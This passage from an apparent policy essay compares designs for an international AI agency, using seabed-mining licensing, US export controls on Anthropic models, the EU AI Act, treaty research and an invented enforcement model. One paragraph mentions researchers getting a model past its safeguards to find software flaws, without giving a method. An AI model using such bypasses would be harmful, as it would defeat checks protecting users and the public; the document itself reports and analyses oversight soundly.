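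Five months later, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) signed a 15-year exploration contract with the ISA. The Pacific state of Nauru, which renamed itself Naoero in 2026, sponsors the company. NORI's parent is the Canadian firm The Metals Company. Under the law of the sea, if another state or its citizens effectively control a contractor, that state must sponsor it too. The ISA has generally treated incorporation as sufficient evidence of control, so Canada has not had to sponsor NORI.

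In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make seabed mining easier under American law, including in international waters. The Metals Company soon announced plans to seek permission to mine through its American subsidiary, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) explains. The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created the ISA, and relies instead on a 1980 act of Congress. The subsidiary has applied for many of the same areas that the parent's ISA contracts cover, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The ISA has been writing rules for commercial mining since 2014 but has not finished them, so it was unclear when an international mining permit would be available.

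The ISA opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. NORI sued the ISA on 5 June 2026 and asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry. According to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the judges let the ISA continue but told it to follow due process, explain its questions and give NORI a reasonable time to answer. PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports that the ISA's council extended NORI's contract for five years two days later. Naoero welcomed both decisions. The Metals Company thus kept its exclusive international rights while it sought a permit from a country outside the system.

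The American process has not finished. On 30 September conservation groups sued the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for certifying the subsidiary's exploration application without publishing the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company has also applied to explore and mine in the Pacific's Clarion-Clipperton Zone under a single combined application, and NOAA received an amended version in March. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). That decision may not be the final permit, because after public comments closed on 19 October NOAA still had to decide whether to certify the application and then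 study the environmental effects (Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Opens Public Comment on The Metals Company USA Deep Seabed Mining*, 2026).

Antsygina writes in *The ISA's Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties* that the ISA is considering asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on this kind of unilateral mining. An opinion might deter ISA members from buying the minerals or helping the company, but it would not bind the United States.

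A frontier developer could use the same tactic. If an international agency refused it a licence, its subsidiary in a country outside the treaty could apply for one there. This might be easier for the developer than for The Metals Company, because the developer would not need access to a particular stretch of the Pacific.

### How one government's order cut off every user

The American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how far a home state's power can extend. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend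 access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country.

The order did not apply to American users, but they lost access too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Dutch members of parliament later asked their government about a shutdown for people who were not US citizens. State Secretary Aerdts corrected them in written answers, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (2026), explaining that all users had lost access. The Dutch government had received no advance notice.

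The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

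In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Unless it does, anyone may export the models or transfer them within a country without a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

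The practical harm abroad was probably small. Aerdts judged that Dutch companies had enough good alternatives to one missing model, though no European developer offered anything comparable to Fable or Mythos. Some European lawmakers were more alarmed and spoke of an American "kill switch".

In the made-up case, country A could likewise cut off the researchers in C and the customers in D within hours, whatever certificates those countries held. An international licence would prevent this only if A had promised to consult other members first, and governments rarely give up emergency powers over exports.

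### What the EU can demand of a foreign developer

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company or its data centres are located. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the Union, who keeps the technical documents and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking its duties must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of most open-source models do not have to appoint a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk.

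The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary;
- require a provider to reduce a serious risk;
- order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU;
- fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

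If D were the EU and the made-up developer had a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

This is direct inspection by a body that needs no permission from the developer's home state. Few other host states have anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law, and only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

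It is disputed whether EU rules change what developers do elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe one view, that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Another view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view seems more plausible for measures taken during training than for extra filters, which are much easier to switch on for one region.

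The place-of-sale rule also leaves much of a developer's activity beyond the EU's reach. The Commission can demand information about training in B, but it can't send officials into a data centre there without B's consent. A developer that uses a powerful model only in its own research abroad may never put it on the EU market. A fine matters only while the company wants European customers or has European assets that a court can seize.

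### When anyone can download the model

A and B can oversee the developer as before until it publishes its model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. After that, anybody with suitable hardware can run a copy, and D has no sale to forbid. The copies keep working even if the IAIO withdraws B's certificate or an agency revokes the developer's licence. Anthropic could obey the June order because customers reached Fable 5 through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. It could not have switched off copies that people had downloaded.

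A user in state F might then remove the safeguards, and another in state G might use the altered model in a cyberattack. Blaming the original developer for everything would discourage developers from publishing models, including fairly harmless ones. But blaming only the user who altered the model would ignore the developer's decision to publish something that others could easily make dangerous.

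Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider, with a provider's responsibilities, if the changes use more than a third of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶. Removing safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so this test would leave the user in F without a provider's duties. The test is less well suited to changes that make an existing model more dangerous than to changes that produce a substantially new one.

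None of the four assignment rules works well after a model is published. Incorporation and control still identify the developer, but the developer can no longer recall the model. The location of computing is little help when the model may be running on thousands of machines. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which a domestic regulator or an international agency can intervene effectively, and a licence that covers only training would not cover that decision. This is becoming more important because freely available models are approaching the most advanced closed ones, according to Aerdts.

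### Does direct licensing close the gaps?

Among states that join, direct licensing would close the gap that BCCI exploited. One agency could compare the developer's plans in C with the chips it used in B, and no regulator could assume that another had done the work. A system that certifies states could achieve some of this if the IAIO required one regulator to take charge of each developer and audited how well that regulator supervised the developer's whole group. But the regulator would still depend on foreign regulators for much of its evidence.

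Direct licensing mainly moves the gap to countries outside the treaty. The Metals Company could avoid the ISA's licensing system by applying to a country that had never joined. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty, most frontier developers would be outside it, and the agency would have few gaps left to close. If both joined, a developer could still look for a smaller country willing to host it, but it would have trouble finding enough chips there.

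A direct licence also gives a developer a legal basis for challenging the agency. NORI won an order about the ISA's procedures while the ISA's inquiry was still under way. Such challenges protect companies from arbitrary treatment, which matters when an agency can stop their business. But an inquiry that takes a year may be too slow for a model that the developer will replace in six months.

Finally, the agency would have to decide which company holds the licence. NORI has the ISA contract, while a sister company is applying in Washington. An AI treaty could make every company under common control responsible for the others, so that a developer could lose its licences if an affiliate trained a forbidden model elsewhere. The agency would then need to know who really owned each company, which banks and governments often fail to find out even for ordinary firms.

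## Could either design be enforced?

Knowing which company broke the rules is of little use unless someone can make it stop. Both designs leave enforcement to governments, which would close their markets or send officials into a laboratory. There are serious doubts about both approaches, including among people who want an agency.

### Would the agency ever fail a great power?

Trager and colleagues fear that their regime could unravel if a key market left. That risk would give the IAIO's board a reason to find the American or Chinese regulator adequate regardless of what the auditors reported.

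The FATF's record with great powers is not very reassuring. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest grade on whether authorities can find out who owns a company. Congress responded in January 2021 with a law that required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and the FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. The country's other grades were good enough to keep it off the grey list, so its absence from the list isn't evidence of favouritism, but the reform lasted only as long as the US government supported it. Russia is a more awkward case, because the FATF suspended its membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not put it on the black list despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

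One remedy would be to take the decision away from the board and let the auditors' verdict stand unless every member votes to overturn it. The World Trade Organization has used a rule like this since 1995. A panel's ruling takes effect unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. But the United States got around this rule by blocking the appointment of appeal judges. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeal court has had too few judges to hear new cases, so a government that loses can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

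Milder penalties would be easier to impose. From January 2014 to April 2015, the FAA kept India in Category 2, which mainly blocks a country's airlines from adding flights to the United States. Certified states could likewise keep using a decertified country's existing models and refuse only new ones. That might work against a middle-sized country. Doubt about enforcement against the United States still looks justified, because few governments would give up every new American model to uphold an audit.

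### Finding uncertified AI in imported products

Vadim Kozyulin, a senior researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, doubts that anyone could keep track of AI. He gave his reasons in an October 2026 Lenta.ru article on whether an IAEA for AI is possible, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*. Developers may keep advanced work secret, and AI has a great many users, spreads quickly, often has both civilian and military uses, and can be part of many other systems.

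Kozyulin called verification of a comprehensive ban practically impossible in technical terms. The broader judgement that an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely comes from Lenta.ru's paraphrase, not his quoted words. He did not discuss inspecting a few large developers, and most of his reasons are weaker objections to that than to the IAIO's import rule. An inspector at a training site knows where the model is, whereas a customs officer has to recognise AI after someone has built it into another product.

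Trager and colleagues point to chain-of-custody schemes as a partial answer. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, certifies the firms that handle its wood between the forest and the shop. New technical standards attach a similar record of origin to digital files. Under such a scheme, a software importer might have to show which models its suppliers used.

The import rule would be harder to enforce for AI than for wood, which has a physical origin. A programmer can paste in code written by an uncertified model and leave no trace of it. A certified developer could also train its own model on an uncertified model's answers. Governments could put the burden of proof on importers. Since June 2022, American customs officers have presumed that goods from China's Xinjiang region were made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Large firms with reputations to protect would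 probably comply with such a rule for AI, but small online sellers might not.

How much this matters depends on the ban's purpose. If the aim is to put pressure on an uncertified country, the ban only has to stop most of the revenue. Subscriptions and large contracts are fairly easy to find because the money passes through banks. But a ban meant to protect people from a dangerous model has to stop nearly all use, since one criminal with access may be enough to cause the harm.

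### Audits that take longer than a training run

An FATF evaluation can take up to 18 months, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. Even annual audits would usually miss a particular training run. Auditors who visited a country for one week a year, chosen at random, would have about an 18% chance of being there during a given 60-day run.

The usual reply is that the auditors don't need to be there, because the domestic regulator is supposed to catch the breach and the auditors examine its files afterwards. An agency can also ask questions between audits. Trager and colleagues note that ICAO can send a state a "mandatory information request" about part of its safety oversight, and the IAIO could do the same when a new model caused alarm. Other governments would not have to wait for the answer. After a Russian airliner from Sharm el-Sheikh airport crashed in the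 Sinai desert in 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the airport without waiting for an international audit.

These replies work for breaches that a government can still put right. They are weaker when a developer has already published a dangerous model's weights or when inspectors arrive late. The IAEA plans its inspections around how quickly a state could turn a given material into a bomb, so it aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month but allows a year for low-enriched uranium. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, asks whether detection would come soon enough to be useful for AI. Nobody has yet worked out equivalent deadlines for AI, which would depend on how soon a new model could do harm.

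### An inspectorate without police

An international inspector who finds an illegal training run cannot arrest anyone or seize the chips. Even Trager and colleagues, who would let small states hire the IAIO to monitor their firms, leave legal penalties to the home state.

Some researchers would build the penalty into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips need to run, or making chips deactivate themselves when they exceed a limit on computation. It also suggests trade restrictions for those who cheat. Finke describes a more ambitious idea from earlier work, in which members collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would give members a power over each other that no arms-control agency has today. But each would have to accept that a rival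 could switch off its best AI, perhaps during a war.

Finke therefore assumes that no such system exists. In that case, material penalties would do little to restrain great powers, which would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is worth most to a country that expects to keep gaining from trade with other countries. If advanced AI made a country much less dependent on trade, that country would have less reason to protect its reputation.

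Another possible penalty is the end of the agreement itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if one side detects the other cheating, it can immediately abandon the agreement too. The cheater then loses much of the advantage it hoped for, which may deter it from cheating. The threat is weaker if the cheater has secretly learned to bypass the limits on its chips, because the other side may need time to remove the limits on its own chips and would start at a disadvantage. Only the leading AI powers can make this threat, since a country like Canada could not deter the United States by leaving a treaty.

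Governments could at least decide in advance how to respond to a breach. In the agreement that Daley imagines between the United States and China, developers would have to declare large training runs, and national law would bind the laboratories and data-centre operators. A joint secretariat would check their records. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. They would still have to carry out the response, but a government that did nothing would be visibly violating its commitment.

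### When a state withdraws its consent

In their dispute with Iran, IAEA inspectors lost access, and by November 2026 they had been unable for about a year and a half to verify the country's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western powers told the agency's board that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out and accused Iran of "stonewalling".

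Iran gives a different reason. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* that Iran refused to discuss inspections while the American president was threatening new attacks on its nuclear facilities. It promised to resume its safeguards obligations in full when conditions allowed. It also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and demanded that the agency keep what it learned confidential. In June 2025 Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began, and they have still not seen it.

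Iran has kept inspectors out without renouncing its obligations, so stricter rules on leaving a treaty would not have helped. North Korea, by contrast, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto powers in AI governance, concludes that states can leave with limited consequences. The UN does not accept North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke notes, but this did not bring the inspectors back.

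Scher and colleagues' draft requires a year's notice to discourage states from leaving. In its notes, they also envisage sanctions after a state has left, citing those the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006. Another option in the notes is to put important data centres in third countries, where members could confiscate or destroy them if their owner withdrew. This option doesn't depend on the departing state's goodwill, but the United States and China would have to place some of their most valuable equipment abroad.

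Tight exit rules could also discourage states from joining. Finke expects states to prefer agreements they can plausibly leave, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. States that do join may break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

State certification reduces this problem somewhat. A government that turned auditors away would lose its certificate without anyone having to prove a breach, and the trade restrictions would follow. It would still be difficult to punish a great power.

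### A veto at the Security Council

An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would refer its worst cases to the UN Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a decision. Trager and colleagues consider this route too slow and political for AI.

A recent vote on Iran supports them. On 17 September 2026 the UN Security Council considered an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia argued that the underlying resolution had expired in October 2025 and that the meeting had no legal basis. Western diplomats accused the two countries of shielding Iran.

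In an AI case, the accused state might be a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain in some votes on peaceful settlement, but not in votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China could therefore each veto penalties against themselves. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* recommends that AI institutions include safeguards against this kind of shielding.

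Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the General Assembly now meets to debate each veto and discussed the one on Iran on 1 October. The Assembly can embarrass a permanent member but cannot impose binding sanctions. Avoiding the Security Council is more practical, because governments can restrict their own trade without its permission. The IAIO's penalties would work this way, and a treaty on direct inspection could use the same penalties.

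### Could inspectors understand what they saw?

Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, the best-known international inspectorate, was sceptical about governing AI in a July 2026 interview. RIA Novosti's headline, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), says that he opposed global control of AI, but his quoted words are milder. He said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, because the world of algorithms is so complex that it is almost impossible to take in what is happening in Russia, China and the United States. He asked how anyone could put all of that in one bag and pretend to manage it.

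Grossi then recommended a practical approach based on some common criteria. He thought it very important to work with the leading AI companies, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, to get certain minimum guarantees. He did not mention inspectors, licences or certificates. His scepticism is about governing all of AI, and his alternative resembles direct oversight more than the certification of states. The comparison with Rosatom is imperfect, because Rosatom is a state corporation and the Russian government backs its promises in a way that the American government does not back OpenAI's.

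An agency could answer Grossi's objection by only running agreed tests on the largest models, since it then wouldn't have to understand everything that happens in three countries. But its staff would still need to interpret the results, which few people can do. Governments could lend experts, as they have long done for the IAEA, though other members might suspect these experts of spying.

AI systems could also help inspectors read code and training records. Daley warns that better analysis would expose more breaches but also more of a developer's secrets. A state might respond by giving inspectors less to analyse. The IAIO's auditors would need much the same expertise as the inspectors.

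### What research on other treaties has found

Most of these arguments rest on a few well-known cases. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their colleagues looked for broader evidence in a 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties.

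The researchers included only treaties between more than two countries. These covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters, security, and trade and finance. They converted the results to a common scale and combined those of the 82 better-quality studies. They had already announced comparisons by policy area and enforcement mechanism in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which makes it less likely that they went looking for a striking result.

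According to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only the treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five areas, the only design feature that seemed able to improve results was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Audits and inspections are both forms of oversight, so the study gives little reason to expect much from either design without a penalty.

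Trager and colleagues go slightly beyond what Poirier and Hoffman report when they cite the study in support of trade penalties. The study found that treaties *about* trade and finance work and, separately, that penalties may help other treaties. It did not test a safety agreement with a trade penalty, which is what the IAIO would be, so it supports the IAIO only indirectly.

Some other findings also favour the IAIO. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to have larger effects, and those from economic organisations such as the OECD did better than those from UN agencies. Trager and colleagues would consider starting with a small group, probably outside the UN. Less encouragingly for treaty drafters, the effects were largest around signature, much smaller after ratification, and absent when studies measured from the treaty's entry into force. Negotiating together may influence governments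 more than the legal duty does.

Governments often join treaties they already intend to keep, which can make a treaty look effective in such research when it changed nothing. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this bias is a real problem but argues that a treaty can both attract willing states and restrain them. Penalties raise a similar problem, because governments may agree to them mostly where they expect to comply. In some areas, there was also too little good research to show an effect.

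### A simple model with invented figures

A small calculation can show when each design is more likely to correct a breach by a developer. All the figures are invented.

Under state certification, there are two ways to correct the breach. The domestic regulator may act by itself, with probability *r*. If it doesn't, an audit may expose its failure, with probability *a*, and the state may then act, with probability *s*:

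probability of correction = r + (1 − r) × a × s

Under direct inspection, the inspectors must detect the breach, with probability *d*, and the home state must then enforce the rules, with probability *e*:

probability of correction = d × e

Suppose audits expose 40% of the regulator's failures (a = 0.4) and inspectors detect 60% of breaches (d = 0.6). The state acts on half of the exposed failures in the first two cases below (s = 0.5) and on none in the last (s = 0).

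| Home state | r | s | e | State certification | Direct inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable regulator | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Captured regulator, but the state honours outside findings | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| State that shields its firm | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

State certification does better when the domestic regulator is capable, because the regulator usually deals with a breach before any outsider is involved. If the regulator is captured, meaning that it serves the industry it is supposed to oversee, direct inspection does better because the inspectors supply the evidence that the regulator failed to collect or chose to ignore. If *a*, *s*, *d* and *e* keep their values from the first two rows, the two designs perform equally well when the regulator acts on 42.5% of breaches.

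In the second row, direct inspection would lose its lead if inspectors detected only 40% of breaches, because both designs would then correct 36%. In the third row, direct inspection would only match certification even if inspectors found every breach, because the state would act on only a fifth of them. The third row is the worst case of the national-champion problem, and neither design solves it.

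### What the model leaves out

The model treats the probabilities as independent, but a state that shields its firm would probably also obstruct inspectors. If obstruction halved the detection rate in the third row, direct inspection would correct only 6% of breaches. Auditors would face obstruction too, but that wouldn't change the result in this row because the state already ignores them.

The model's figures for direct inspection also leave out breaches that the domestic regulator finds by itself. A country that admitted inspectors would normally keep its regulator, so the last column is too low for any country whose regulator finds some breaches. The model also does not cover licensing, under which an authority could refuse permission before a breach occurred.

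Another problem is that the model assumes a state is much more willing to act on an inspector's report (0.9) than on an audit (0.5). This is partly justified, because an inspector identifies a particular breach, while an audit may lead the government to reform its regulator without going back to the old case. But market penalties might make a state take audits just as seriously. With *s* at 0.9, certification would correct 49% of breaches in the second row, compared with 54% for direct inspection.

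The model also leaves out how long a correction takes and how serious a breach is. It counts a correction after two years the same as one after two days, and a late report the same as the theft of an AI model that can help make a biological weapon. An agency would therefore score well if it caught most of the minor breaches but none of the serious ones.

The model also starts from a breach, although enforcement is partly meant to prevent breaches. Suppose a developer cares only about money and expects to gain $100 million by breaking a rule. A fine of more than about $185 million should deter it if the chance of punishment is 54%, but the fine must exceed about $278 million if the chance is 36%. Large fines can therefore make up for weak detection, but only if the state is willing to collect them.

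Finally, a government cannot calculate how much cheating to tolerate. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have needed the inspections.

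## Designs that combine the two

An international AI agency could audit a state's regulator and also examine developers, much as WHO rates medicine regulators and inspects factories. Combining the two might help because, in the model above, certification did better than inspection when the regulator was capable and worse when it was captured. The two can be combined in at least four ways, and the answers to the four sorting questions depend on which is used.

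| Design | Whom do the rules bind? | Whom do the examiners examine? | Who gives permission? | Who punishes a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring on request | The state, and developers through its law | IAIO staff examine developers for the state | The home state | The home state |
| Division by importance | Developers, through a treaty or national law | The agency examines the largest, domestic regulators the rest | The agency for the largest, domestic regulators for the rest | The same bodies |
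| Sampling | The state, and developers through its law | The agency examines the regulator and a few of its cases | The domestic regulator | The home state punishes developers; other states can punish the home state |
| Accredited auditors | Developers, through national law or a contract | Private auditors examine developers; the agency examines the auditors | The agency approves auditors; national law decides whether developers need a good report | National authorities punish developers; the agency can drop an auditor |

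### Monitoring for states without a regulator

Trager and colleagues propose an optional service for small or poor states. The IAIO would monitor a country's developers at its government's request. IAIO staff would do the technical work, but the state would impose any penalty. The state would avoid the cost of building a technical agency, updating it as standards change and protecting the secrets it held. It might also get its certificate sooner.

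The service could also make a small state's oversight more believable. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to a lift company's. He said a sign that the owner of the house had inspected the lift might be less credible than one from the company.

In 1985, Indonesia made a similar arrangement for its notoriously corrupt customs service. It hired the Swiss company SGS to check most imports before they left the exporting country, while the state went on collecting the duties. Customs officers took back the inspections in the 1990s. Outside examiners can therefore do a weak authority's work for years, but only as long as the government wants them.

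The main weakness is that the IAIO would judge its own work. If its inspectors missed an illegal training run, its auditors would have to mark the country down for their colleagues' failure. Trager and colleagues expect that it might cost less to certify states that use the service, but the saving would be a bad sign if it came from checking the inspectors less carefully. A separate body could audit these countries instead.

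Monitoring on request would ease the shortage of experts in small states, but it would not make a government punish a developer it wanted to protect. Pooling expertise also does not guarantee good supervision. The FAA, for example, gave a low rating to the aviation regulator that Caribbean states share.

### The largest developers for the agency, the rest for the states

The European Central Bank (ECB) has divided banks in this way since November 2014. It supervises the most significant banks in the euro area directly, along with those in any other EU country that joins the scheme, and oversees the national authorities that supervise the rest. A bank normally counts as significant if it meets any one of these criteria:

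- its assets exceed €30 billion;
- its assets exceed €5 billion and 20% of its country's GDP;
- it has significant business across borders;
- it has asked for help from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund;
- it is one of the three most significant banks in its country.

The ECB can also take over the supervision of a smaller bank to keep standards consistent. The ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025) shows that it used this power to keep Lithuania's Artea bankas under direct supervision after the bank no longer qualified as one of the country's three most significant.

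The ECB has directly supervised 112 banking groups since 1 January 2026. National authorities supervised 1,828 in late 2025, which held about 15% of banking assets, according to the ECB's annual report. The ECB therefore supervises about 6% of the groups but most of the assets. A joint team of ECB and national staff supervises each large bank, and in 2025 the ECB launched 163 on-site inspections of these banks.

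The best evidence on whether this works comes from German lending records. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) studied companies that borrowed both from a bank that had moved to ECB supervision and from one that stayed under national supervision. They compared the banks' risk weights, which determine how much capital a bank must hold against a loan. Because the borrower was the same, a difference in the weights was probably due to the bank or its supervisor.

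Before the ECB took over, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than the smaller banks did for the same company, although their losses on such loans were higher. National supervisors had apparently been lenient with them. After the takeover, the larger banks' weights rose by about 7 points relative to the others, and the favouritism disappeared.

ECB supervision had two drawbacks. The large banks' models became worse at distinguishing good borrowers from bad among the less risky loans, while the models of nationally supervised banks improved. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the ECB treated banks more equally but knew less about them. Risky lending also moved to the smaller banks, whose supervisors were more lenient.

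Official reviews are mixed. The European Commission judged in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) that the system works well overall, though some joint teams lacked language skills or technical expertise. The EU's external auditors found that the ECB was too lenient with the riskiest banks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). The ECB (2023) replied that bad loans had fallen. The ECB may well be stricter than the national supervisors were, but still not strict enough.

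Arnal and Thomadakis note that the large banks' main capital ratio rose from 12.7% in 2015 to 15.6% in 2023. This increase is less informative because global capital rules also became stricter in those years.

An AI agency could similarly oversee the five or ten developers with the largest training runs directly. This would address the worry about national champions if the German results carry over to AI. If the agency could also take over smaller cases, it could step in when a small firm found an unusually efficient training method, which a computing threshold might miss. But developers might move dangerous work to affiliates or partners just below the threshold, as risky loans moved to smaller banks.

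The loss of information could be worse in AI, where so much depends on unpublished methods. *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union* (Colliard, 2013) models this trade-off. Local supervisors are more lenient, partly because they ignore some of the harm to other countries, but banks have less reason to hide things from them. It can therefore be best for local and central supervisors to share the work, with more weight on the central supervisor when more of the harm crosses borders. The damage from a frontier AI system could easily cross borders, which favours a strong agency, but Colliard's analysis also suggests keeping national staff on the agency's teams.

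### Repeating a few of the regulator's checks

Under sampling, the agency certifies the state but checks some of the regulator's work itself. Its inspectors choose a few cases, visit the developers and repeat some of the tests. If they find a serious fault that the regulator missed, the agency counts it as evidence against the regulator, which is still responsible for dealing with the developer.

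The United States does something similar with imported meat. It first decides whether another country's inspection system is equivalent to its own, and that country's authority then approves the plants that may export. American auditors visit the authority and some of the plants, and inspectors check meat when it arrives. In 2017 they turned away 11% of fresh beef from Brazil, compared with about 1% of shipments from elsewhere, and the United States banned fresh Brazilian beef. It lifted the ban in 2020, after American auditors had returned to Brazil.

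The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, also used a sample to test the ECB. Its *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement* (2023) looked at 10 of the roughly 110 banks the ECB supervises, all 10 with high levels of bad loans. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests testing private AI auditors by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. The same test would work for a regulator.

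A small sample can easily miss a rare mistake. Suppose a regulator makes 40 licensing decisions a year and gets four badly wrong. Inspectors who repeat ten decisions chosen at random have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. If only one decision is wrong, the chance of finding it is 25%, and it might concern the most dangerous model of the year. Inspectors could concentrate on the riskiest cases, as the EU's auditors did, but would then learn little about the regulator's ordinary work. They should probably choose some cases by risk and the rest at random.

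Sampling mainly helps when a regulator hides its laxity behind trade secrets. In the earlier example, a certificate raised China's confidence in an American regulator to only 64%, because auditors passed half of lax regulators. If spot checks cut that share to a quarter of lax regulators, and strict regulators still passed 90% of the time, China's confidence would rise to 78%.

But sampling depends on having many cases to choose from. A country may have thousands of meat plants but only three frontier developers. Inspectors who visited one developer a year would soon visit them all, so the state would in effect have accepted direct inspection. The agency could reduce this exposure by sampling individual decisions instead of whole companies, and by repeating tests on the developer's premises under managed access.

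### Private auditors whom the agency approves

The Forest Stewardship Council, which runs the best-known label for sustainable wood, writes the standards and leaves private firms to certify forests against them. A separate organisation approves and monitors those firms. The forest's owner pays for the audit and hopes to recover the cost by selling the wood at a higher price. The Council's assembly gives equal votes to environmental, social and economic members to stop the timber industry from taking over the Council.

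*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a comparable system for developers, in which an "auditor of auditors" would set standards, inspect audit firms and withdraw approval from bad ones. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. Several governments could appoint and remove the new body's board members, to keep any one government from controlling it. Of the recent proposals, this is the closest to international accreditation.

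American lawmakers have moved faster, but only within the United States:

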